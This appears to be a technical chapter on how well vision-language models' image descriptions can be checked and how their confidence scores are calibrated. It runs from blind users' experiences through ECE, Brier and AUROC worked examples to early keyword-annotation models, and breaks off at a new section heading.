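# Calibration and verifiability of vision models' descriptions of images

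## Descriptions, claims, confidence and calibration

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. ChatGPT and Gemini contain such models, as do Be My AI and Seeing AI, two phone apps that tell blind people what is in front of the camera. A description is the text a model produces about what an image contains, and a hallucination is a statement in a description that the image does not support. Some readers have no good way to compare a description with its image. They can instead use evidence from other sources that bears on a statement, and a numerical prediction of how often similar statements are true.

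Suppose a blind woman photographs her kitchen counter and her phone reads out, "A red kettle stands next to two mugs and an open can of pears. One of the burners is on." This description contains at least seven claims, where a claim is a single statement that can be true or false of the image by itself: there is a kettle, it is red, there are mugs, there are two of them, there is an open can, it holds pears, and a burner is on. She can check the kettle and mugs by touch, the burner by feeling for heat, and the pears with a barcode reader or by tasting them. To check that the kettle is red, she needs a colour sensor, a sighted person or another model, which may make the same mistake as the first. Touch also tests the kitchen rather than the photograph. If a third mug stood outside the frame, she would find three mugs on the counter even though "two mugs" was true of the image.

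The error rate of image descriptions depends on whether one counts individual claims or whole descriptions. If a description makes ten claims, each with a 0.9 chance of being true, and the errors are independent, it has a 35% chance of containing no errors. Published reports sometimes confuse the two rates. In the abstract of *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) give 87.8% as the error rate of the claims that LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model, made about everyday scenes. In their results, the same 87.8% is the share of responses that contain an error. The second reading fits their experiment better, since the experiment measures whole responses.

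### Where direct checking fails

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI tools to identify products. One respondent got "canned peaches" for a can of pears, in a household where the husband is allergic to peaches. Others reported frozen shrimp described as frozen chicken, and wrong names for medicines. Such half-right answers are harder to notice than absurd ones, because a can of peaches feels the same as a can of pears. More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never check a product description with a sighted person. The paper also tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people. The best model identified 98% of products in photographs without flaws, but only 75% in photographs with flaws such as blur, bad framing or rotation, which people who cannot see the product usually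 cannot detect.

Users' impressions are a poor substitute for such a test. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024 and collected 551 diary entries. Of the initial descriptions, 91.8% contained no hallucination, but each was only one sentence long and so made few claims that could be wrong. When participants asked follow-up questions, 22.2% of the answers were incorrect, and some of the errors were ones a listener would not notice, such as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Participants still rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. Low satisfaction ratings came mostly from people who already had some idea of the right answer, so a high rating may only mean that the user had nothing to compare the answer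 with.

Most people can look at a brain scan but lack the expertise to tell whether a description of it is right. One remedy is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number with each answer ("verbalized confidence"), accept the answers above a cut-off and send the rest to a clinician. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested this with eight models on 3,888 brain MRI slices. On the slices from patients treated for glioma, a brain tumour, no cut-off kept errors at or below 5% of accepted answers for any model, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight. With 10% errors allowed, they could accept one model's answers on 24.4% of these slices and every other model's on at most 2.5%. A lay reader may not even notice that the model had no image to describe. In a Carnegie Mellon test covered by The National's *Patients warned off using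 AI chatbots for self-diagnosis as flaws revealed* (2026), 18% of replies contained a diagnosis although the researchers had attached no image.

Captions can also be too numerous to check, even when a librarian could easily compare any one of them with its picture. *Institutional Books* (2026) documents software that extracts pictures from digitised book collections and captions them by machine. The developers release the captions "as is" and warn that some are likely to be plausible but false, especially for ambiguous historical pictures. They describe quality assessment as subjective and labour-intensive, and are exploring human checks on samples. A sample can be used to estimate the collection's average error rate, but identifying which of the unsampled captions are wrong requires a score for each caption.

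Sometimes a description can't be checked because the image is no longer available. The LAION datasets, which developers used to train image models, hold captions and web addresses instead of pictures, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that many of those addresses have stopped working. AI assistants with long-term memory lose access to images by design. According to *MemLens* (2026), they store a caption or numerical summary of each picture, which loses counts, attributes and positions, and they can't go back to the pixels to answer a question. *V-Mem* (2026) audited 21 errors on one type of question. In all of them, the stored conversation correctly named the thing in the picture, but the answering model, which received only text, followed the stored description instead. For example, it answered "Blue Mosque" where the conversation had Hagia Sophia. Telling the model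 to treat the description as a guess lowered its score over 468 questions from 0.895 to 0.745, because the same confident descriptions were also the source of many right answers.

### How a model produces a description

The model first turns the image into numbers. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Google's Gemma 3 and a related model. A component called the vision encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 lists, called visual tokens, one for each area of 56 × 56 pixels. The introductory text *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the encoder mixes information between patches, so each token reflects both local detail and the picture as a whole.

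A further step converts the visual tokens into the format that the language model uses for text, and they enter it together with the user's request. Text also comes in tokens, here words or parts of words. From everything it has received so far, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next. In the notation of Li and colleagues, with V for the visual tokens, X for the request and y₁ … yₘ for the tokens of the description Y:

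p(Y | X, V) = p(y₁ | X, V) × p(y₂ | X, V, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | X, V, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

After "an open can of", the model might give "pears" a probability of 0.48 and "peaches" 0.41, with the rest spread over other words. If it picks "pears", the woman in the kitchen hears the same sentence she would have heard if the probability had been 0.99, because the description doesn't include the probability. Garg and colleagues note that most description tools for blind people offer little information of this kind, such as a confidence rate or a list of likely alternatives.

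The probability a model gives a word needs careful interpretation because it depends on both the image and all the words before it. If "kettle" and "teapot" would both fit, they share the probability and each looks doubtful. A word can also get a high probability with little support from the image if the earlier text makes it likely.

Tests on text-only questions suggest that how certain an answer sounds is a poor guide to whether it is correct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) sorted answers to exam questions by how certain they sounded. Of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, 15.22% were wrong, and the Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whatever the wording. In the experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people generally overestimated the models' accuracy and could not tell from the models'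 ordinary explanations how likely an answer was to be correct.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is any number meant to be higher when a claim is more likely to be true. It may be a token probability, a stated confidence, or something a separate program computes. A score is calibrated if, for every value c,

P(true | score = c) = c

so that of the claims scored 0.8, 80% are true. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, state the condition for robots, where "true" becomes "the robot completed the task", and it carries over to claims unchanged. Models often miss it by a wide margin. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, put questions about medical images to eight models, and all eight were overconfident. The most accurate of them was right 65.1% of the time, at a mean confidence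 of 95.4%.

Calibration is a property of groups of claims. If a model describes a can of peaches as "pears" with a score of 0.8, the model may still be perfectly calibrated, since one in five claims with that score should be false. Calibration is also specific to the kind of image, so scores that match a model's accuracy on daylight photographs may not match it on dark ones.

Discrimination is separate from calibration. It measures how well the score ranks true claims above false ones, regardless of the score's scale. If calibrated scores were all halved, their ranking would stay the same, but they would be too low to match how often the claims are true.

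Researchers mostly use three measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the claims into groups with similar scores, takes the gap between average score and share true in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share true in group − average score in group|

The Brier score, with cᵢ for the score of claim i and yᵢ equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, is the mean squared difference between the two:

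Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the scores equal the true probabilities. It reflects both calibration and discrimination. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

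For example, a model might score 100 claims from descriptions of kitchens. It gives 60 of them a score of 0.9, and 48 of these are true. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.6, and 24 of these are true. The share of true claims is 0.8 in the first group, a gap of 0.1 from the score, and 0.6 in the second, which leaves no gap. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the claims gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

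To compute AUROC, we compare each of the 72 true claims with each of the 28 false ones, which makes 2,016 pairs. The true claim has the higher score in 48 × 16 = 768 pairs. The scores are equal in 48 × 12 + 24 × 16 = 960 pairs, and each of these counts as half, which adds 480. AUROC is 1,248 ÷ 2,016, or 0.62.

There is a trivial way to improve the ECE. Overall, 72% of the claims are true, so give every claim a score of 0.72. There is now one group, its average score equals its share true, and ECE is 0. Every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. The reader who gets these scores learns how good the model is on average and nothing about the pears. An honest repair is to replace 0.9 by 0.8 and leave 0.6 alone:

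| Scores given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 and 0.72 (constant) | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 (repaired) | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |

With the original or repaired scores, a reader who sets a cut-off can lower the share of false claims from 28% to 20% by keeping only the upper group. With the constant score, the reader can only keep all the claims or none. The Brier score ranks the three correctly, but the differences are so small that a reader who saw only the first two values might think they were the same.

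At least one real model gives a nearly constant score. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, asked small models to name the dish in 100 food photographs, each shown clean and with 18 kinds and degrees of damage. One two-billion-parameter model was right about 90% of the time and almost always stated a confidence near 0.9. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56. The average token probability of the same answers had a worse ECE, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95. Choosing between the two by ECE would therefore have favored the stated confidence, which barely separated right answers from wrong ones. This is a single-author preprint on an easy multiple-choice task, so the 0.95 should not be expected elsewhere. The mismatch between ECE and AUROC can occur on any task, because it follows from how the two are calculated.

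A near-constant score also loses its calibration when conditions change. In a companion preprint, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Ferdous darkened the photographs until the same model was right on only 22% of them, and its mean stated confidence was still 0.87. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, because the other preprint reports 60% accuracy for the same model and the same degree of darkening. Different prompts or rules for matching answers may explain the gap.

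ECE depends on how claims are grouped. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) uses ten groups of equal width between 0 and 1, a common choice, but Byun and colleagues point out that an overconfident model gives nearly all its claims scores close to 1, which leaves the other groups almost empty. They prefer groups with equal numbers of claims. Within a wide group, a claim scored too high can also cancel out one scored too low. Small samples make ECE noisy as well. In the kitchen example, the proportion of the 60 high-scored claims that are true has a standard error of about 0.05, which is half the gap in question. The standard error is larger if several claims come from the same photograph.

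Anyone who evaluates a confidence score should therefore report both calibration and discrimination. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of language models, reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together for this reason. The constant score has a low ECE and a low AUROC. A high ECE with a high AUROC is preferable, because rescaling can correct the calibration. Byun and colleagues sharply reduced the calibration error of their medical models this way, and AUROC did not change.

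### The order of work

Testing a description starts with splitting it into claims, because a single sentence can be right about one object and wrong about another. A person or a source with access to the image then labels each claim true or false. Next, each claim gets a score based on the model's probabilities, its stated confidence, or a comparison with other answers and other programs.

The labelled and scored claims form a calibration set for correcting the scores and choosing a threshold. The system abstains on claims below the threshold by withholding them or the whole description. Conformal methods choose the threshold so that a stated error rate holds on new images of the same kind. The next step is to test whether the description depends on the image at all, since a model can be right about a typical kitchen from general knowledge of kitchens. The title of *Vision-language models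 for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) makes the same point about X-rays. The last step is to decide how to tell the woman in the kitchen that the kettle is almost certain and the pears are not.

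## Word probabilities in early image annotation models

In the early 2000s, programs described images with keywords rather than sentences. They chose the keywords from a fixed list of a few hundred and computed an explicit probability for every word on the list. Each word in an annotation such as "tiger, grass" is a separate claim that the image shows the thing named, so the annotation does not need to be split into claims. These models are obsolete, but they are small enough that one can follow a word's probability from the pixels to the final score, and vision-language models still have several of the same problems.

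Early image annotation models were meant for search. In *Matching Words and Pictures*, Barnard, Duygulu and colleagues (2003) describe newspaper archivists who attach keywords to incoming photographs so that journalists can find them later, and they suggest that a program could do some of this work. A journalist who searches for "tiger" can look at the results and skip the wrong ones, but a blind reader can't spot errors by looking at the image, so a measure of success that suits the journalist may be wrong for the blind reader.

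### From regions to words

Duygulu, Barnard and colleagues (2002), in *Object Recognition as Machine Translation*, treated image annotation as translation from image regions into English words. They trained their model on 4,500 stock photographs from the Corel collection, each with four or five keywords from a vocabulary of 371. The keywords are assigned to the whole photograph, so the data don't record which part shows, for example, a tiger.

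The program first segments each photograph into regions that look uniform, usually five to ten. It describes each region by 33 numbers for colour, texture, size, position and shape. K-means clustering then sorts the regions from all the photographs by the similarity of their numbers into 500 groups, which the paper calls blobs. The program then keeps only the blob for each region, so two regions in the same blob always get the same word, however different they look to a person.

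What remains is to fill in a table t(w | b), the probability of word w given blob b. For each blob, the probabilities of all the words add up to one. If someone had marked which region each keyword belongs to, the program could fill in the table by counting. If it already had the table, it could work out which region each keyword probably belongs to. Expectation maximisation (EM) deals with this circularity by starting from a guess and alternating between the two steps. In the first step, each keyword of an image divides one unit of credit among the image's blobs:

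credit of word w to blob bᵢ = p(i) × t(w | bᵢ) ÷ Σₖ p(k) × t(w | bₖ)

Here p(i) is the assignment probability, the chance that the keyword belongs to the i-th region before one considers which word it is. In the second step, the program sums the credit for each word-blob pair over all images and divides by the blob's total to get a new table.

Duygulu and colleagues also re-estimate the assignment probabilities in every round. In a later version, *Translating images to words for recognizing objects*, Duygulu and Baştan keep them equal, on the grounds that neither the regions nor the keywords have a meaningful order. p(i) then cancels out, and one can do the calculation by hand.

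Suppose there are only two images. Image 1 has the words "tiger" and "grass" and the blobs b1 and b2. Image 2 has the words "grass" and "sky" and the blobs b2 and b3. At the start every word is equally likely for every blob, so each word's credit is split equally between the two blobs in its image. Blob b1 receives 0.5 from "tiger" and 0.5 from "grass". Blob b2 occurs in both images, so it receives 0.5 from "tiger", 0.5 from "grass" in each image, and 0.5 from "sky". Its total is 2, so t(grass | b2) is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, and "tiger" and "sky" get 0.25 each.

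In the second round, "tiger" has a probability of 0.5 for b1 and 0.25 for b2, so two thirds of its credit goes to b1 and one third to b2. "Grass" has a probability of 0.5 for every blob, so its credit is still split equally. Blob b1 has 0.67 from "tiger" and 0.5 from "grass", so t(tiger | b1) rises to 0.67 ÷ 1.17 = 0.57. Blob b2 has 0.33 from "tiger", 1 from "grass" and 0.33 from "sky", so t(grass | b2) rises to 1 ÷ 1.67 = 0.6.

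| Entry | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t(tiger given b1) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| t(grass given b1) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| t(tiger given b2) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| t(grass given b2) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| t(sky given b2) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A third round gives 0.64 for "tiger" and 0.69 for "grass". The program has begun to learn which region is the tiger without being given that match, but only because image 2 shows b2 and "grass" without b1 and "tiger". With image 1 alone, all the entries would stay at 0.5. Duygulu and colleagues had this problem with foals, which almost always stand on grass in the Corel photographs, so the model confuses the two words. Barnard and colleagues expect that marking the regions by hand in a small number of images would be enough to resolve such ambiguities.

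To annotate a new photograph, the program segments it into regions, finds the nearest blob for each region, and picks that blob's most probable word.

### Withholding words and merging them

Only 80 of the 371 words could appear in an annotation, because the other 291 did not have the highest probability for any of the 500 blobs. The absence of one of those 291 words therefore gives no information about the image, and a user who doesn't know this may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

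The 80 remaining words were not all reliable either. Some blobs have no word with a high probability, perhaps because the regions are too small to have a distinct identity. Duygulu and colleagues therefore let the program refuse to predict: it assigns a word only if

t(word | blob) > threshold

and otherwise leaves the region without one. This is abstention on single claims. They evaluated it on 500 test photographs with two measures for each word. Precision is the share of the images given the word that have it among their own keywords, and recall is the share of the images with that keyword that the program finds. With no threshold, "sky" had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.34. With a threshold of 0.2, recall fell to 0.58 and precision rose to 0.44. The program was more often right about the sky, but it mentioned the sky less often, and more than half of its mentions still had no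 support in the keywords. "Petals" was the exception among the better words, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50 at every threshold. The authors propose choosing the threshold by performance on the training data, which comes without the guarantee on new images that conformal methods provide.

Words that the program can never predict still take up probability in the table, so Duygulu and colleagues removed them and ran EM again on the remaining 80. At a threshold of 0.2, five of the words they list as good had recall above 0.4 and precision above 0.15 before refitting, and thirteen did after. But refitting raises the probabilities themselves, so a threshold of 0.2 is less strict than before. It is fairer to compare precision at the same recall. "Sky" reaches a recall of 0.58 at a threshold of 0.2 before refitting and 0.3 after, and its precision at that recall rises from 0.44 to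 0.47.

A more thorough solution would let the model learn during training that some regions have no word. Translation researchers do this by adding an empty word to every sentence. When Barnard and colleagues tried this with images, the model tended to attribute all the words to empty regions and assign the empty word to all the real regions. They went back to a threshold. They call it crude because regions without a proper keyword still distort the table during training.

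The program predicts some words poorly because it can't distinguish them from others. Trains and locomotives look the same, and eagles and jets are both large dark shapes against the sky. Duygulu and colleagues measured the similarity between words by comparing their associated blobs, merged the most similar words, and ran EM again, each time setting the number of clusters to three quarters of the vocabulary. After three rounds, the cluster of "kit", "horses", "mare" and "foals" had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.27, compared with 0.58 and 0.27 for "horses" on its own.

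Part of this gain comes from making the claim weaker. If the program predicts "train or locomotive", the evaluation counts it as correct when either word is among the keywords. The reader loses nothing when the words are that close in meaning, but other clusters put together "jet", "plane" and "arctic", or "sun", "ceiling", "cave" and "store". The second of these scored better than most single words, at 0.62 and 0.35, but it tells the reader little about the image. Merging is useful when the model can't make a distinction that the reader doesn't need. A household with a peach allergy does need to tell canned pears from canned peaches. The merged claim "canned fruit" wouldn't help with that, but it would at least avoid naming a fruit that the model can't identify.

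### Scores against plain word frequency

Barnard and colleagues compared Duygulu's table with several models that don't sort regions into blobs beforehand. Most of these models use hidden units called nodes, each of which produces certain words and certain kinds of region. The nodes form either a single chain that serves all images or a tree, in which nodes near the root are common to many images and those near the leaves are specific to a few. In the "independent" variants, nodes produce words and regions separately. In the "dependent" variants, a node that explains little of the image also contributes little to the words. In the "correspondence" variants, nodes produce words and regions in pairs. The remaining type, based on latent Dirichlet allocation, is a topic model in which each image has its own mixture of topics and each topic has its own typical words and regions.

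The data came from 160 Corel discs, each holding 100 photographs on one subject, such as aircraft. For each of ten trials, the researchers drew 80 discs, trained on three quarters of their photographs and tested on the rest. They also tested on photographs from the discs they had not drawn, which is closer to how a model would be used on someone's own photographs. The vocabulary had about 155 words.

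They compared every model with a word-frequency baseline, which gives each word the same probability for every image, equal to the word's share of the keywords. This baseline doesn't use the image, but it is hard to beat because annotators so often wrote "sky", "water" or "people". They therefore report every score as an improvement over it.

The simplest of their three measures lets the model name as many words as the image has keywords and takes the share that are correct. Word frequency alone gets about 0.19. A second measure uses the probabilities themselves. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a target distribution p, which gives each of the image's K keywords a probability of 1/K, and the model's distribution q:

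KL = Σ p(w) × log( p(w) ÷ q(w | image) )

The sum runs over the image's keywords, and a keyword to which the model gave almost no probability makes it very large. The remaining measure is a normalised score:

score = r/n − w/(N − n)

where N is the size of the vocabulary, n the number of keywords the image has, r the number of words predicted correctly and w the number predicted wrongly. The table gives the improvement over word frequency on each measure for four of the models. In each cell the first number is for new photographs from the training discs and the second for photographs from other discs.

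| Model | Share of keywords found | Normalised score | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain, dependent | 0.102 / 0.059 | 0.167 / 0.076 | 0.714 / 0.268 |
| Tree, dependent | 0.108 / 0.039 | 0.179 / 0.072 | 0.739 / 0.132 |
| Blob translation | 0.073 / 0.029 | 0.111 / 0.016 | 0.433 / −0.072 |
| Topic model | 0.050 / 0.038 | 0.107 / 0.041 | 0.401 / 0.171 |

With about three keywords per image, an improvement of 0.1 in the share of keywords found amounts to only 0.3 more keywords per image. The model finds 0.9 on average, compared with 0.6 for word frequency. On photographs from other discs, every model lost much of its advantage except the topic model, whose advantage was the smallest to begin with.

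The blob translation model shows why to test the probabilities as well as the choice of words. On the unfamiliar discs it retained some discrimination, finding slightly more keywords than word frequency did, but its KL result was negative, so word frequencies alone would have given a user better probabilities. On its training photographs the same model had a KL improvement of 1.347, among the better results. The confident predictions it had learned for its 500 blobs did not hold for new subjects.

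The normalised score penalises false words too lightly when the vocabulary is much larger than the number of keywords. It gives 0 for predicting nothing or the whole vocabulary, and 1 for a perfect answer. With Duygulu's vocabulary of 371 words and an image with 4 keywords, a correct word adds 1/4 = 0.25 and a false one subtracts 1/367 = 0.0027, so one correct word outweighs 91 false ones. A program that lists all 4 keywords and 91 false words therefore scores 0.752, slightly more than the 0.750 for a program that lists 3 keywords and no false words.

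With such a score, a model can raise its expected result by listing words that are probably wrong. If a word has a probability p of being among the keywords, adding it changes the expected score by p/n − (1 − p)/(N − n), which is positive whenever p is greater than n/N. Here n/N is 4/371, so adding any word with more than about a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Barnard and colleagues set their cut-off very low, at a word probability of about 0.003. They estimate that a typical model then needed roughly 40 guesses to find 80% of an image's keywords, compared with 70 when guessing by word frequency. With three keywords per image, about 38 of the 40 guesses are wrong. That may be acceptable to an archive that wants every tiger photograph to turn up in a search, but such a list would be useless as a description read aloud.

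### Probabilities that sum to one

In all of these models, a word's probability is its share of a fixed total. Duygulu and Baştan get the probabilities for a whole image by averaging the table entries over its regions:

p(w | image) = (1 / number of regions) × Σ t(w | b)

With the table from the worked example, the model assigns image 1 probabilities of 0.39 for "tiger", 0.51 for "grass" and 0.10 for "sky". Even if the table were perfect, "tiger" and "grass" would get 0.5 each, although both are certainly in the image. In an image with eight regions, a tiger that fills one of them can't get more than 0.125 if the other regions have nothing to do with tigers. Each number estimates the chance that a keyword drawn at random from the image's list is that word. This is different from the probability that the image contains a tiger, and no threshold on the "tiger" number can reliably determine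 whether one is there, because each word's share shrinks as the image gets more crowded.

This also affects comparisons between images, as Feng, Manmatha and Lavrenko pointed out in *Multiple Bernoulli Relevance Models for Image and Video Annotation* (2004). If one news picture has the single keyword "face" and another has "face", "male face" and "Bill Clinton", a perfect model of this kind gives "face" a probability of 1 in the first and 0.33 in the second. A search for faces would then rank the first picture higher, although both certainly show a face.

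Their solution builds on relevance models, which Jeon, Lavrenko and Manmatha (2003), in *Automatic Image Annotation and Retrieval using Cross-Media Relevance Models*, had adapted from text search. A relevance model has no table that links single blobs to single words. It compares the whole new image with every training image J and combines their keywords:

P(w, b₁ … bₘ) = Σ P(J) × P(w | J) × P(b₁ | J) × … × P(bₘ | J)

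The sum runs over all training images. A training image that shares many blobs with the new image makes the product large, so its keywords count for more. This brings in context, because an orange region beside grass and water will match photographs of tigers better than photographs of cars. Jeon and colleagues reached a mean precision of 0.41 on the 49 words for which Duygulu's translation model had published results, against 0.20 for that model, but their P(w | J) was still a share of a total.

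Feng and colleagues replaced it with a separate yes-or-no probability for each word v, known as a Bernoulli distribution:

P(v | J) = (μ × δ + Nᵥ) ÷ (μ + N)

Here δ is 1 if training image J has the word and 0 if it doesn't, Nᵥ is the number of training images with the word, N is the total number of training images, and μ is a tuned constant. The model multiplies P(v | J) for each word present and 1 − P(v | J) for each word absent. The probabilities of "tiger" and "grass" can now both be close to 1. Feng and colleagues also stopped using segmentation and blobs. They cut each Corel image into 24 rectangles and compared the rectangles' colours and textures directly.

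The yes-or-no probabilities account for little of the large reported gain over the translation model. Mean precision over the 260 words in the Corel test set was 0.06 for the translation model, 0.16 for an earlier relevance model with segmented regions, 0.22 for the same model with rectangles, and 0.24 once each word also had its own probability. The last change made more difference when images were ranked for a query word. Mean average precision, which is high when the correct images come first, rose from 0.26 to 0.30. This fits the "face" example, since dividing a total among words distorts comparisons of one word across images more than comparisons of words within one image.

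Later results with neural networks show the same pattern more clearly. Dutta, Verma and Jawahar (2018), in *Automatic image annotation*, trained networks on the same image features with different final layers. A softmax layer makes the word probabilities sum to one, while a sigmoid layer gives each word its own probability between 0 and 1. On MS-COCO, a collection with 80 labels, changing from softmax to sigmoid raised mean average precision from 59.5% to 67.7% for ranking images by a given word, but only from 80.3% to 82.4% for ranking words within a given image.

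A separate probability for each word is a step towards calibration but doesn't guarantee it. For a word that occurs in 450 of 4,500 training images, if μ is 500, the formula gives 0.19 for a training image that has the word and 0.09 for one that lacks it. If μ is 40,500, it gives 0.91 and 0.01. The probability for a new image is a weighted average of such values, so it depends heavily on μ, but μ doesn't affect how images rank for that word. Precision, recall and mean average precision, the measures that Feng and colleagues report, therefore can't show whether the probabilities are calibrated.

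### Missing keywords and misplaced ones

All these evaluations take the human keywords as the truth. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, their model annotated three test photographs that plainly show sunsets with "sunset", but the evaluation counts these annotations as errors because the annotators had not used the word. Duygulu and Baştan likewise attribute most of the wrong words in their sample annotations to missing keywords.

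Barnard and colleagues argue that missing keywords don't matter much when the aim is to compare models, since every model faces the same gaps. This holds for rankings if no model is better than the others at finding what annotators leave out. It doesn't help someone who needs to know how often a model is right when it predicts "sunset". The gaps also depend on what the image shows, since annotators always mention tigers but only sometimes mention people, as the same paper notes. Suppose 100 images show people and annotators wrote "people" for 60 of them. A detector that finds all 100 and makes no mistakes has a measured precision of 0.6. Recalibrating its scores on these keywords will lower them to 0.6, making them well calibrated as predictions of what an annotator would write.

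Missing keywords also distort training. Tang, Boujemma and Chen (2008), in *Modeling Loosely Annotated Images with "Imagined" Annotations*, tried to fill the gaps before training a topic model by adding words that often occur with an image's given keywords, weighted by how often they do. The share of correct words among the top five rose from 14.1% to 17.6%, measured against the original, incomplete keywords. But because the additions come from word statistics alone, one photograph with the keywords "herd", "plane", "tree" and "zebra" received "jet" and "runway".

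The model in *Learning Semantics for Image Annotation* (Tariq and Foroosh, 2017) assigns an image to themes learned from captions, then annotates it with a theme's most probable words. For one theme, these include "table", "wooden", "walls", "restaurant" and "glasses". The model can also add words from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense associations. Words chosen this way are often true, because restaurants do tend to have glasses, and they may help people search. But they are guesses about any particular photograph, and a reader who can't see it can't tell them from words based on something visible.

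A model can also predict a word that is true of an image but attach it to the wrong region. Barnard and colleagues show a photograph of a car in which the model labelled the tyres "tracks", a keyword that belonged to another part of the picture, and one of horses in which the model placed neither "horse" nor "mares" on a horse. People have to inspect the regions to find such errors. Duygulu and colleagues checked 100 test images by hand and found that when their program predicted "ocean", the region was ocean up to 70% of the time. They could not count the regions it had missed. Barnard and colleagues labelled the regions of 500 images and report that even a word like "people" is hard to apply consistently. They also had to decide whether "ocean" was correct for a region of coral, and counted it as wrong because the water is transparent.

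Hand-labelling image regions is slow, so researchers usually test whether a model's words are right for the whole image instead. Barnard and colleagues caution that a model can pass this proxy test and still attach words to the wrong regions, though a model that fails it can't be placing them well. The proxy misleads in one of their own comparisons. On whole-image annotation, the chain model with paired words and regions beat the word-frequency baseline by 0.067, and the independent chain model beat it by about 0.094, but on the hand-labelled regions the two were level, at 0.101 and 0.099. Barnard and colleagues suggest that the proxy works best where one keyword is hard to guess from another, because a model then can't infer the second word from the first.

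Accuracy on single regions can be poor. Duygulu and Baştan compared a program's region labels with hand labels on 450 Corel images. Of the words they list, "sea" had the best results, with a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.50. "Sky" had a recall of 0.31 and a precision of 0.34. "People" had a recall of 0.32 and a precision of 0.04, so about 24 of every 25 regions labeled "people" were something else.

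### Corel, copied keywords and later models

Most of this evidence comes from Corel photographs, and the collection makes the task easier than it should be. Duygulu and colleagues' version has 5,000 photographs from 50 discs, each holding 100 pictures on one topic. The training and test photographs come from the same discs, so a model can do well by recognising which disc a photograph came from. The drop in scores on unfamiliar discs shows how much this helps.

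Because Corel had been criticised as too easy, Feng and colleagues also tested their model on frames from television news. Its mean precision there was 0.26 over 110 words, about the same as the 0.24 over 260 words on Corel. This isn't strong evidence that the method works on harder images. The frames came from only twelve half-hour recordings and were split at random, so the training and test sets could contain frames from the same programme. Many frames also had the keywords "graphics and text" and "text overlay" only because of the station's logo.

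In *A New Baseline for Image Annotation* (2008), Makadia, Pavlovic and Kumar asked whether the field needed its complicated models and tested a simpler method that copies keywords from similar images. The method measures the distance between two images in seven ways, three based on colour and four on texture, scales each distance to lie between 0 and 1, and averages them. It then copies keywords from the training image nearest to the new one, the most frequent first, until it has five. If there are too few, it adds words from the next nearest images, favouring words that are common among those neighbours and that often occur with those already chosen. Makadia and colleagues report that this method beat the best published methods on Corel and on two larger collections, one of holiday and nature scenes and one labelled by players of an online game.

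On Corel, the nearest training image will often be a picture from the same disc, which probably explains part of the method's success there but can't explain its success on the other two collections. The method ranks words without computing a probability for any of them, and it always makes a prediction. It could still get the best scores because the standard tests had come to require exactly five words for every image, and so had little to do with probability. Corel images have about 3.4 keywords on average, so even a perfect program would get only about 68% of its five words right. The tests gave a program no credit for stopping after three words when the rest were uncertain.

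Later methods produced probabilities again. Dutta and colleagues describe TagProp, which weights the neighbours' keywords and passes the result for each word through its own S-shaped curve, mainly to help rare words. Another approach trains a separate classifier for each word and converts its scores into probabilities with a similar curve (Platt scaling). Neural networks with sigmoid layers followed. They need far more training data than Corel contains, and Corel's use declined. When given the same neural features, older and newer methods performed similarly on the two largest collections that Dutta and colleagues tested, so much of the progress since 2002 seems to come from the features.

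They also found that results depend on how one averages. Averaging over images gives most weight to frequent words like "sky", while averaging over words counts a rare word as much as a common one. Of the five methods tested on a collection of holiday and nature photographs, the separate classifiers had the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) when averaged over images, at 53.5%, but the second worst when averaged over words, at 38.5%. The average over images is more useful to someone who reads many descriptions of ordinary scenes, and the average over words to someone who depends on a description to mention an unusual object.

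A network with 80 labels and a sigmoid layer comes closest to giving each claim its own probability, but its labels are far too coarse to tell someone in a kitchen whether a can holds pears. Vision-language models can name the pears, but they compute probabilities for the next token instead of for the objects in the image.

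## Splitting a description into claims and deciding which are true

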